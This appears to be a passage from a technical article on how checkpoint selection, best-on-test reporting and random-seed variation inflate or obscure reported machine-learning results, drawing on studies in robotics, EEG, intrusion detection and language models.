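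On that task, the reporting rule determines which method looks better. ACT leads by 2.7 points at the peak, but DP leads by 1.6 on the last five checkpoints. The standard errors across runs for the last-five scores are about 1 point for ACT and 4 for DP, so there is no good evidence that DP is better. Over all nine tasks, the order of the four methods is the same under both rules.

The fall from 97.0% to 27.2% on closing a dishwasher is far too large for this kind of noise to explain, and Zhang and colleagues cite it as a genuine decline late in training. But every episode of this task starts from the same state, so 100 episodes are not 100 independent tests. A small change in the model could turn nearly all of them from successes into failures. The two averages also don't show whether the runs declined steadily or kept jumping between good and bad checkpoints.

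This one task accounts for about half of DEAS's average gap. Without it, DEAS's average gap is 6.6 points, and all four methods have average gaps between 5.0 and 7.0 points.

The training settings may partly explain the remaining gaps. All four methods kept their learning rate constant to the end, so the schedule would not have reduced the fluctuations in the weights. DP, which had the smallest average gap, was also the method that the researchers tested with a running average of its weights. That fits the effect of averaging on the toy parabola, but the methods differ in too many other ways to attribute DP's smaller gap to averaging.

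### Scoring the chosen checkpoint on other data

Choosing a checkpoint on one set of data and scoring it on another can separate luck from a real improvement. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, did this with models that classify emotions from electrical recordings of the brain. Participants watched film clips, each counted as one trial. The researchers divided the test trials into two pools, A and B. They picked the best checkpoint on A and scored it on B, then swapped the pools and averaged the results.

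They also varied the number of checkpoints to choose from. Each run lasted 80 epochs, and they chose from either five evenly spaced checkpoints or all 80. If the extra checkpoints only add chances to get lucky, the score should rise on the pool used for selection but not on the other pool.

When training and test trials came from the same recording session, searching 80 checkpoints instead of five raised the score of DGCNN, a graph-based network, by 6.24 points on the selection pool. On the other pool, the score changed by −1.24 points, with a 95% interval from −2.67 to 0.26. The same search raised the score of a simpler network, an MLP (multilayer perceptron), by 1.96 points on the selection pool and changed it by −0.16 on the other. The experiment used 300 training runs and data from 15 people.

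The result was different when the models trained on one session and faced trials from another. The researchers used three data sets and 276 further runs:

| Data set | Network | Gain on the selection pool (points) | Gain on the other pool (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | DGCNN | 8.06 | 4.47 |
| SEED-IV | DGCNN | 7.95 | 4.27 |
| SEED-V | DGCNN | 9.08 | 2.75 |
| SEED | MLP | 5.14 | 4.20 |
| SEED-IV | MLP | 6.21 | 2.20 |
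| SEED-V | MLP | 4.67 | 0.23 |

DGCNN kept between 30% and 55% of its gain on trials that were not used to choose the peak, and the 95% intervals for all three retained gains exclude zero. For the MLP, only the interval on SEED excludes zero. Some of these peaks were therefore real improvements that the model lost with further training, although a good deal of the measured gain was luck.

It isn't clear why the two designs give different results. The set of 80 checkpoints includes early models, from epochs 1 to 15, that the set of five leaves out. When Suo and colleagues repeated the same-session comparison using only epochs 16 to 80, the gain still failed to carry over. But the designs also differ in the amount of training data, the make-up of the pools and the scaling of DGCNN's inputs. Every run used the same optimisation seed, so the intervals mostly reflect differences between people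 rather than between repeated training runs.

The retained gains also depended on having labels from the target session. When the researchers chose checkpoints using a separate validation session, increasing the number of candidates from five to 80 made no clear difference for any of the six combinations. Better checkpoints existed, but someone without labelled trials from the target session couldn't have found them this way.

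### How large the bias gets in practice

Research on intrusion detection shows how much choosing models or settings by their test performance can add to published scores. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) inspected the code of nine released detectors, which turn a computer's record of processes, files and network connections into a large graph and flag suspicious nodes. They found that four used test labels to select a model or its settings. Two of these, Orthrus and Velox, used test performance to pick checkpoints.

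To measure the effect, the researchers trained Orthrus and Velox 40 times each on data from two computers. Each run made 12 passes through the data, with seven checkpoints to choose from. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how many attack campaigns a detector finds at each level of precision.

| Computer and detector | Best on test | Epoch that suits the other 39 runs | Last checkpoint |
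|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS, Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| CADETS, Velox | 0.334 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| THEIA, Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.311 | 0.274 |
| THEIA, Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

Using the last checkpoint instead of the one that scored best on the test set lowered the average score by 0.16 to 0.33, which was more than 40% in every row. On each computer, the same detector scored higher with either choice of checkpoint. So two methods can keep the same ranking even when the selection rule badly inflates both scores.

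The middle column tests whether training went on too long. If all runs peaked at about the same epoch, a researcher could find that epoch from the other 39 runs and stop there. Moon and colleagues found that stopping there did about as well as using the last checkpoint, so most of the extra score came from peaks that each run reached at its own time. The experiment used the same attacks to choose checkpoints and to score them, so it doesn't show whether those peaks would help against other attacks. These four configurations are also more extreme than most. The last checkpoint scored lower in 26 of 30 configurations, but the median drop was only 0.032.

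Hu and Tang studied the same kind of selection outside ordinary training. In a self-improvement loop, a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. Each accepted rewrite is like a new best checkpoint, although the weights do not change. After 20 rounds with 16 selection questions, the score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

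Such a loop can appear to make progress when there is none. One experiment started from instructions that already worked well and used 16 questions to select rewrites. Over the first four runs on each of two tasks, the reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points, while accuracy on the other questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0. A loop that keeps only rewrites with higher scores on the same questions produces a log that rises and then levels off almost by construction. A plot of the best score so far has this shape for any training run, including one that is getting worse, so its plateau is not evidence of convergence.

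Fresh data remove the average bias in a reported gain but leave single estimates uncertain. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions, the bias disappeared on average, and the typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains researchers want to measure.

### The older argument against reporting the best model

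Bajgar and colleagues objected in 2018 to papers that train a model several times and report only the best result. Much of their argument also applies to the best checkpoint of one run. The expected best score rises with the number of candidates, so two teams that tried different numbers can't compare their best scores fairly, and papers often leave the number out. A method also has no "best performance" independent of the number of tries, because with enough tries even an extremely unlikely result will turn up.

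They also point out that a claim about the best model is nearly impossible to refute, because it means only that one copy of the model once reached a certain score. If other researchers repeat the training ten times and do much worse, the original claim is still true.

However, Bajgar and colleagues do not reject best scores altogether. A company may well train several models, test them all and deploy the winner, in which case the average model is of little interest to it. For that situation they propose to report the expected result of choosing the best of n candidates, with n stated. Under a normal approximation, the expected test score of the candidate that does best on validation data is

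μ + ρ · σ · κ(n)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the candidates' test scores, and ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores. If ρ is zero, choosing a candidate by its validation score does not improve the expected test score, however many candidates there are. In their experiments with repeated training at fixed settings, the rank correlation was only 0.10 for an image classifier and 0.18 for a reading-comprehension model.

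The formula agrees with the earlier example of 20 checkpoints whose true rates and errors both vary by 5 points. With a test set of the same size, σ is 7.1 points and ρ is 0.5, so the expected gain is again 6.6 points. The chosen checkpoint's validation score would be 13.2 points above average, but its score on a separate test would on average be only 6.6 points above.

### What early stopping can establish

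Early stopping is the standard justification for using a peak. Training usually improves a model's performance on new data up to some point, after which the model may fit quirks of its training set and do worse on new data. The program therefore tests the model on a validation set at intervals and saves the best checkpoint. It typically stops once the validation score has failed to improve for a set number of checks, because a single bad check is often noise.

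The researcher then scores the saved model once on a test set. Choosing the checkpoint by its validation score biases that score upwards, but not the test score, because the test set wasn't used to make the choice. Later training doesn't affect anyone who uses the saved copy.

The case for saving good checkpoints is especially strong in reinforcement learning, where the model's own behaviour generates the data for its next update. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, describe policies (the rules a model uses to choose actions) that repeatedly improve, deteriorate and recover during a single run. In their simulated control tasks, both the last policy and the best of those tested periodically could perform well below the best policy the run had visited. They recommend using validation episodes to select a policy within a fixed computing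 budget. However, the best policy visited is itself identified by taking the maximum score, so the scores must be precise to measure how far a selected policy falls short of it.

Early stopping works only if the validation score measures what the user cares about. *RACE* (2026) discusses robot policies that learn from demonstrations, where a common validation loss is the average difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's. This loss can be lower for a policy that matches the demonstrator closely almost everywhere but makes one large mistake that ruins the task than for a policy that differs slightly at many steps and still succeeds.

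Moon and colleagues saw a related problem when they chose checkpoints by the loss on attack-free validation data. In one group of ten models, this rule selected the first checkpoint six times.

Using validation data also has a drawback. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares four ways of choosing an epoch from one 100-epoch run of an image classifier. The score is mean average precision, from 0 to 100. The harder test uses images where an object appears without its usual companion, such as a keyboard without a mouse.

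| Training data | Choice of epoch | Epoch | Score on the harder test | Score on all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the training set | lowest validation loss | 36 | 22.0 | 55.4 |
| 80% | best validation score on hard images | 79 | 22.9 | 55.2 |
| 80% | best combined validation score | 68 | 23.0 | 55.3 |
| 80% | last epoch | 100 | 22.9 | 55.0 |
| 100% | last epoch | 100 | 23.9 | 55.7 |

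The scores were mostly steady late in training, so the three later epochs gave nearly the same results. Choosing the epoch with the lowest loss gave a score about a point lower on the harder test, although slightly higher on all categories. By using the last epoch, Kim and colleagues could also train on the images they would otherwise have held back for validation, and this helped more than any selection rule. If a run has really settled, early stopping may not justify holding back data for validation.

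### A good model and a method that settles

Early stopping supports the claim that a run produced a good model if the saved checkpoint scores high on data that wasn't used to select it. The claim that the method settles at that level also requires later checkpoints to keep scoring that high.

The three DEAS runs on closing a dishwasher, a task with a single starting state, had an average peak of 97.0% but a last-five average near 27%. Since no score can exceed 100%, every run must have had a checkpoint at 91% or better. The standard error of the last-five average was only about 3 points, so all three runs lost most of that performance and ended near 27%. A plot of one of these runs up to its peak could have suggested reliable convergence.

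Early stopping can be reliable even if the curves always fall after the peak. The recipe then includes the selection step, and a run succeeds if the model it returns has a true score of at least L. The recipe is reliable if selection on the validation data finds a good checkpoint in nearly every run. Showing this takes repeated runs of the whole procedure, including the selection.

*Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains language models to carry out tasks in a computer's command line, assesses peak performance and stability separately. For every method, it picks the checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks and scores it on a separate benchmark. A competing method that deteriorates late in training is therefore still scored on its earlier, better checkpoint. To judge stability, the paper examines the full training curves.

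### Choosing what to report

The four common rules answer different questions:

| Rule | What the score describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | the model that a user gets at the planned end | a single noisy score, which may fall on a brief dip or rise |
| Mean of the last k checkpoints | typical performance near the end | it can hide swings, and no single model need have that score |
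| Best on validation, scored on test | the model that a user gets from training plus selection | it needs suitable extra data and gives no information about later checkpoints |
| Best on test | the highest score that the run happened to record | it is biased upwards and rises with the number of checkpoints |

Of the four numbers, the mean of the last k checkpoints is the most useful for judging whether a run settled, as long as the researcher fixes k in advance. Zhang and colleagues gave this reason for using the last five in BiGym 2.0. The mean is also less noisy than the last score, but the reduction in noise is smaller when the checkpoints' errors are correlated. With 100 episodes per checkpoint and a success rate of 50%, averaging five checkpoints cuts the standard error from 5 points to 2.2 if their errors are independent. If the checkpoints share the same episodes and their errors have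 a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 3.9.

Reports of averages should still include the individual scores, because a steady run and an unsteady one can have the same mean. Five checkpoints at 74% have a mean of 74%, and so do four at 90% and one at 10%. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), which compares methods that learn from fixed data sets, accepts averages over late checkpoints as valid but notes that they measure a different quantity from the final model's score. It also describes a competing method whose paper doesn't specify the checkpoint rule clearly enough for others to reconstruct it. When the rule is unclear, a difference of a few points between methods may come from the rule.

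Best on test is the hardest of the four to defend, because researchers can usually get a fair score by retesting the same checkpoint. They reload the peak checkpoint and the ones just before and after it, then run each on fresh episodes, preferably several hundred. If the peak's score drops to the level of its neighbours, the original high score was probably luck. If it stays clearly above them, the saved model is worth keeping, but training did not settle at that level.

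## How much do repeated runs of the same recipe differ?

Retesting a checkpoint shows how good that checkpoint is, but another run of the same recipe may produce a better or worse one. Image classifiers with plenty of training data usually finish within a point or two of one another, but in reinforcement learning and in fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a new task), the gaps can exceed ten points and some runs fail completely. Runs with almost the same accuracy can also differ widely on other measures.

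### Sources of randomness

Much of the randomness is deliberate. The training program draws random starting weights, shuffles the data, and often crops or mirrors images at random, which is called data augmentation. Many networks use dropout, which switches off a random set of units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In reinforcement learning, the model also samples its own actions or answers and learns from them. Two GRPO runs with different seeds therefore train on different answers from the first step, even if they get the same questions in the same order.

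A seed fixes all of these choices, because programs compute their "random" numbers from it. Two runs with the same seed can still differ. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) traces this to the software and hardware. Programs often load data with several parallel workers, so the order of the batches can depend on which worker finishes first. Libraries may time several algorithms for the same operation at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which can vary between runs. Graphics processors also add up numbers in whatever order their parallel threads finish.

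The order of addition matters because computers round each result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0. Numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the 1 is lost in rounding. Most libraries offer settings that remove some of these effects. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports a test in which one such library ran about 15% slower with its deterministic setting on. These settings help make a run repeatable, but they don't show how runs with other seeds would have turned out.

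Pham and colleagues measured how much software and hardware alone can change the results of training. They trained a large image classifier 16 times on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, with every seed fixed and the same type of graphics card. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. That 2.9-point range is larger than the 0.8-point improvement over the same network that an earlier paper had used to support a new technique. For another network, also with fixed seeds, the time to converge ranged from 2,986 to 7,324 seconds, so the plateau can start more than twice as late in one run as in another. In their survey of 901 researchers and practitioners, 83.8% did not know, or were not sure, that runs with fixed seeds could differ.

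### How a single bit changes a run

Summers and Dinneen tested whether rounding errors could change a network's accuracy by whole percentage points. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 with all randomness switched off, then trained it again after changing one weight by one bit, the smallest change a computer can make. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

After one epoch, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 after three, when one network had reached 41.27% and the other 30.85%. When training ended after 500 epochs, they were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

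The toy parabola helps to explain the growth. Suppose two copies of a run use the same batches and their weights differ by δ. The noise is the same in both, so it cancels, and after one step the difference is

δ(t+1) = (1 − ηh) · δ(t)

If ηh lies between 0 and 2, the difference between the copies shrinks. But the loss of a neural network also has directions with negative curvature, as at a saddle point, and its sharpness can exceed 2/η. In both cases, each step multiplies the difference by a factor larger than 1 in magnitude, so the difference grows exponentially. At 10% growth per step, a difference of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would reach about 0.06 after two epochs of 98 steps each, though real growth is less regular.

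This account fits the results for linear classifiers, whose loss has no negative curvature. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in these models, no test predictions changed. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back, with a standard deviation in accuracy of up to 0.28 points.

The growth stops once two runs are about as different as any two runs of the recipe, so the size and origin of the first difference hardly matter. Summers and Dinneen trained the 14-layer network 100 times for each source of randomness while holding the others fixed:

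| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level library routines | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| All sources except the bit change | 0.26 | 10.7% |

If the four ordinary sources had separate effects that simply added up, the combined standard deviation would be √(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²), or 0.47 points, but the measured value was 0.26. Fixing the starting weights therefore barely makes runs more alike if anything else varies. A small language model showed the same pattern. On MNIST, a one-bit change had a weaker effect than new starting weights, perhaps because the task is easy.

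Runs can also differ when the variation starts later in training. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of the 500 epochs, then let the data order or another source of randomness vary. The final spread was nearly as large as when the runs varied from the start, and it shrank only gradually as they delayed the variation further.

### Spreads over seeds

*Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* reports how much the accuracy of image classifiers varied across 500 random seeds. The gap between the best and worst runs narrowed while average accuracy was rising, but stopped narrowing once the average levelled off. Training for longer after that point was therefore unlikely to bring the runs closer together.

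| Image classifier | Runs | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Lowest and highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 89.01 and 90.83 |
| CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 90.14 and 91.41 |
| ImageNet, starting from a trained network | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 75.25 and 75.69 |

The paper highlights the gap of 1.82 points between the luckiest and unluckiest of 10,000 seeds, which many researchers would accept as a real improvement. But the range grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, its expected size is 2κ(K) standard deviations, where κ(K) is again the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. This formula gives ranges of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.45 points for the three rows, very close to the ranges reported in the paper. The standard deviation is therefore fairer for comparing experiments with different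 numbers of runs. The ImageNet runs shared all their starting weights except those of the last layer, so training from scratch would probably give a larger spread, according to the paper.

Reinforcement learning researchers have reported problems with seeds for longer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average curves differed as if they came from different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016.

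That p-value is hard to interpret, because the points along a training curve depend on one another and ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. Still, a team that had trained only one of the groups could have published its curve as an average over five seeds. The spread was also large for other algorithms. For PPO on the same robot, Henderson and colleagues report a mean score of 2,201 with a standard error of 323 over five runs, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 720, or a third of the mean.

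Results for language models depend heavily on the task. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two models with ten seeds each on tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. One was RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million weights. The other was Llama 3.2 with about 3.2 billion, of which they trained only a small added set. Their tables call the spread "VAR", but the formula includes a square root, so the figures are standard deviations:

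| Task | RoBERTa-large: mean (%) | RoBERTa-large: standard deviation (points) | Llama 3.2: mean (%) | Llama 3.2: standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 92.00 | 0.06 | 89.37 | 0.09 |
| RTE, GLUE version (does one text imply another?) | 85.02 | 1.48 | 85.92 | 3.34 |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version | 72.89 | 16.67 | 68.66 | 2.77 |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 73.00 | 16.83 | 84.20 | 5.17 |

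Tasks with less training data tended to have larger spreads, but the correlation was weak. Llama's results varied less on most tasks, which Bui and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of weights they trained. The two models also differ in size, design and settings, so the comparison can't isolate that cause.

### Small scatter and failed runs

A standard deviation of 16.67 points can describe very different sets of runs. The figures for RoBERTa on the SuperGLUE version of RTE would fit either ten runs scattered widely around 73%, or six runs at 86.5% and four at 52.5%, which is barely better than guessing on a two-way question. In the second case, no run would score near the mean, and the useful number would be the four failures out of ten.

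Some experiments do contain failures of this kind. Pham and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small classic network, 16 times with default settings. The best run reached 99.0% accuracy and the worst 8.6%, about what random guessing gives with ten classes. Four runs ended below 20%. A researcher who trained the network only once, and got one of the other 12 runs, would have had no reason to suspect that the same settings could fail.

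A fine-tuning experiment from August 2026 suggests a milder version of the same problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a language model with about 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. They had spent weeks comparing training sets and schedules before they repeated one configuration with nothing changed but the seed:

| Seed | Average score (%) | Logic score (%) | Answers missing the required final line | Reasoning length (words) |
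|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 |

Scores from three runs of the same recipe spanned 7.7 points, which was more than any effect of data or training recipe the researchers had measured, and this spread overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Two runs nearly agree and one is far lower, which they interpret as an occasional failure more than as ordinary scatter. Part of the drop may come from formatting, since the low run often left out the final line that the grader looks for. Three runs are too few to show how often this happens. They also give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, which is 4.4 points with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7, assuming the scores are roughly normal.

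Only large experiments can show the shape of the distribution of scores. In *Measuring deep learning performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each on image classifiers and models that forecast time series, such as electricity demand. The scores often did not follow a normal distribution, especially in forecasting. Forecasting models also produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classifiers did.

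Among image classifiers, average performance was unrelated to how consistent the runs were. Larger classifiers had fewer outliers, but the spread between their runs was no smaller. Smaller forecasting models had less spread but more extreme bad runs. A single measure of variation can therefore make a recipe look safe even though it occasionally fails badly.

### The measure affects the spread

Runs can have nearly the same accuracy while giving different answers. When Summers and Dinneen trained an 18-layer network on ImageNet 20 times, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points, but pairs of runs gave different answers for 20.7% of the images on average. Bui and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Llama on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Llama's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, but pairs of runs gave different answers on 9.7% of the items.

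Combining several networks reduces the disagreement. On CIFAR-10, Summers and Dinneen averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks, and two such groups disagreed on 2.9% of images, compared with 10.7% for two single networks. This takes ten times as much training. A version that needs less training averages five checkpoints from a single run with a repeating learning-rate schedule, and it reduced disagreement to 6.1%.

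Averages over many classes can hide large differences too. In the 16 fixed-seed runs on CIFAR-100, overall accuracy differed by at most 2.9 points, but accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. This was the most extreme of the 100 classes. The test set probably contained few camels, since the two figures match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21. Even so, someone who needed to recognise camels would have had very different results depending on the run.

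Le and Cao (2026) found an even wider gap between accuracy and another measure, certified robustness, in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds. For 100 test images per network, they ran a program that tries to prove that changing each pixel by up to ε cannot alter the network's answer. Certified robustness is the share of images for which the program finds a proof, within five minutes in this study.

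At ε = 0.007, certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, while accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Accuracy varied so little partly because Le and Cao stopped each run as soon as it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set. The runs may have stopped at different epochs, which could have added to the spread in robustness. That spread also depended on ε, with a standard deviation of 22.3 points at 0.006, where most proofs succeeded, and 20.5 points at 0.008, where most failed.

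The choice of test images does not fully explain the spread on MNIST. Le and Cao divided the 100 images into halves and found that networks' robustness on one half correlated with their robustness on the other at 0.97 to 0.99. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, so the chance choice of images probably mattered more there. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. However, those papers use methods designed to make networks robust, which may produce a smaller spread than the ordinary training in Le and Cao's experiment.

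Language models can even become less alike while all of them improve. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds of models with 14 to 410 million weights. At each checkpoint, they measured how much the predictions of two models p and p′ for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

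KL(p, p′) = Σ p(s) · log(p(s) / p′(s))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens s, and the divergence is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose both models give the correct token a probability of 0.5, so both have a loss of 0.69. If one model gives two wrong tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives the same two tokens 0.1 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.42. The losses are still equal because the loss depends only on the correct token's probability.

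Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases in how much repeated runs differ during training. For about the first 16 steps, all models stayed close to assigning every token the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256, they learned how common each token is, which made them more alike. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they began to use the preceding text, and their predictions moved sharply apart. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The loss fell throughout, so five loss curves would have looked healthy without showing any of these changes. The models disagreed most at the end of training on rare tokens, where they were further apart than at the start.

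With some measures, a different seed can reverse the conclusion. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used GRPO to train a model that reasons in writing before deciding whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. To test whether the content of the reasoning affects the decision, they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler text and counted how many decisions changed, then did the same while keeping the first half. If replacing all of it changes more decisions than keeping the first half, the content matters. Before training, the two tests changed 40.3% and 27.7% of decisions respectively, a gap of 12.6 percentage points.

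They trained three runs with a reward for correct decisions only, and three with an added bonus for decisions that depended on the reasoning:

| Seed | Gap, reward for correct decisions | Gap, with the added bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.046 | +0.080 |
| 2 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| 3 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

With only one run of each kind, the bonus would have appeared to raise the gap slightly (seed 1), raise it a lot (seed 2) or lower it (seed 3). Mendi and Bent tested all six gaps across conversations and found each statistically significant. Those tests are valid for the individual trained models, but they can't show what the reward does in general, because for that question each run again counts as a single observation.

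Other measures hardly change between seeds. All three Greek models in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiment reasoned almost entirely in Greek, although their accuracy differed by up to 7.7 points. The researchers acknowledge that a measure at its maximum has little room to vary, and they consider the length of the reasoning, which stayed between 132 and 152 words, better evidence of stability.

### When the same model gets different scores

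Scores can vary without any new training. Language models usually choose each word at random from their predicted probabilities, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the seed for sampling the answers.

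One of the tests, AIME 2024, has just 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. Across their tests, Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure looks too high. If a model solves problem i with probability qᵢ and its answers are independent, the standard deviation of its score on 30 problems is

√(Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)) / 30

This standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, its value when every qᵢ is 0.5, so the figure of 15 may be a gap between seeds instead. Either way, the noise is large enough to obscure many published improvements. Several papers used reinforcement learning to improve a small reasoning model, but the improved scores all fell within the range that the original model got from repeated testing. Hardware added further variation, with one model's average score on AIME 2024 differing by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

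This evaluation noise needs a different remedy from variation between training runs. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true scores of different runs, and σ the standard deviation of one model's score over repeated tests. If a researcher trains one model and averages K tests of it, the standard deviation of the reported score is

√(τ² + σ²/K)

Suppose the standard deviation is τ = 3 points between trained models and σ = 6 points between tests of the same model. A single test of one model then estimates the recipe's average score with a standard error of 6.7 points. Testing that model ten times reduces the error to 3.5 points, and more retesting can't bring it below 3. Training ten models and testing each once reduces it to 2.1 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluations per model on small tests, which greatly improves the estimate for that model but leaves τ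 unknown.

The Greek experiment had no sampling noise of this kind, because the models always chose the most likely next word and all answered the same questions. The limited set of questions still adds evaluation noise, as the limited set of test images does on CIFAR-10. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put this error at ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions. Papers usually report this kind of error bar, but one of that size would not have shown the 7.7-point gap between their seeds.

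## Can one run reveal how much other runs would differ?

Researchers who have only one run can treat its many epochs as repeated measurements and compute an error bar from them. This error bar describes how well they know the level of that particular run. They can't use it to estimate how much other runs would differ unless something outside the curve links variation between epochs to variation between runs. Researchers have tried to establish such a link through experiments on similar models and through mathematical theories of training.

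### Two kinds of variation

On a plateau, the score of run i at epoch j can be written as

score(i, j) = μ + r(i) + e(i, j)

Here μ is the mean score of the recipe over all possible runs. The run effect r(i) is the amount by which run i lies above or below that mean for the whole plateau, and e(i, j) is the fluctuation from epoch to epoch. As before, τ is the standard deviation between runs, and ω is that of the fluctuations. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging K epochs of one run works like averaging K tests of one model, and the standard error of the estimate of μ is

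√(τ² + ω²/K)

Suppose that τ is 2 points, ω is 1 point and K is 20. A researcher with one run can measure only the fluctuations within it and calculates a standard error of 1/√20, or 0.22 points. The true standard error is 2.01 points, nine times as large. More epochs reduce only the fluctuations' contribution, so the error would never fall below 2 points, however long the plateau lasted.

One run cannot reveal τ because r(i) is the same at every epoch. A run that averages 74% could come from a recipe whose runs all average 74%, or it could be a lucky run of a recipe with a mean of 70%. Maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting such models, would estimate τ as zero because the best fit to a single run sets μ to that run's average.

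The calculation also assumed that each epoch brings fresh information. In practice, the weights at one epoch are close to those at the next, so a run that is slightly above its own average tends to stay there for a while. If neighbouring epochs have a correlation of ρ, and epochs k apart have a correlation of ρᵏ, the variance of the average becomes

τ² + (ω²/K) · [1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/K) · ρᵏ]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. At ρ = 0.8 and K = 20, the bracket is about 7, so the 20 epochs are worth about three independent ones. The error from fluctuations rises from 0.22 to 0.59 points and the total from 2.01 to 2.09. A common shortcut replaces the bracket with (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 9 here, and gives 0.67 and 2.11. The shortcut is accurate only when K is much larger.

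Correlation also makes the curve look steadier than it is. Over 20 correlated epochs, the observed standard deviation would typically be about 0.83 points, because the run is too short to cover its full range. Dividing that by √20 gives an apparent standard error of 0.18, which is lower than before even though the real uncertainty has gone up.

The next table shows how much extra runs help:

| Data | Standard error of μ, independent epochs (points) | Standard error of μ, neighbouring epochs correlated at 0.8 (points) |
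|---|---|---|
| One run, one epoch | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| One run, 20 epochs | 2.01 | 2.09 |
| Two runs, 20 epochs each | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| Ten runs, one epoch each | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ten runs, 20 epochs each | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Ten scores from ten runs are far more informative than 20 scores from one run, although they cost ten times as much training.

τ and ω need not be similar. Suppose half of a recipe's runs end up in a region of weight space where accuracy is about 94%, and the other half in one where it is about 90%. Then τ is 2 points. If the learning rate falls towards zero at the end of training, the fluctuations within each run may shrink from 1 point to 0.1 while the two groups stay 4 points apart. Every curve then looks smoother, but the recipe is no more reliable.

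One run can sometimes reveal how much others would differ. On the toy parabola at a constant learning rate, every long run has the same average loss, so τ is zero and the fluctuations within one run show exactly how much the final losses of different runs would vary. This works only because all runs provably share the same long-run distribution.

### Two simulations that disagreed

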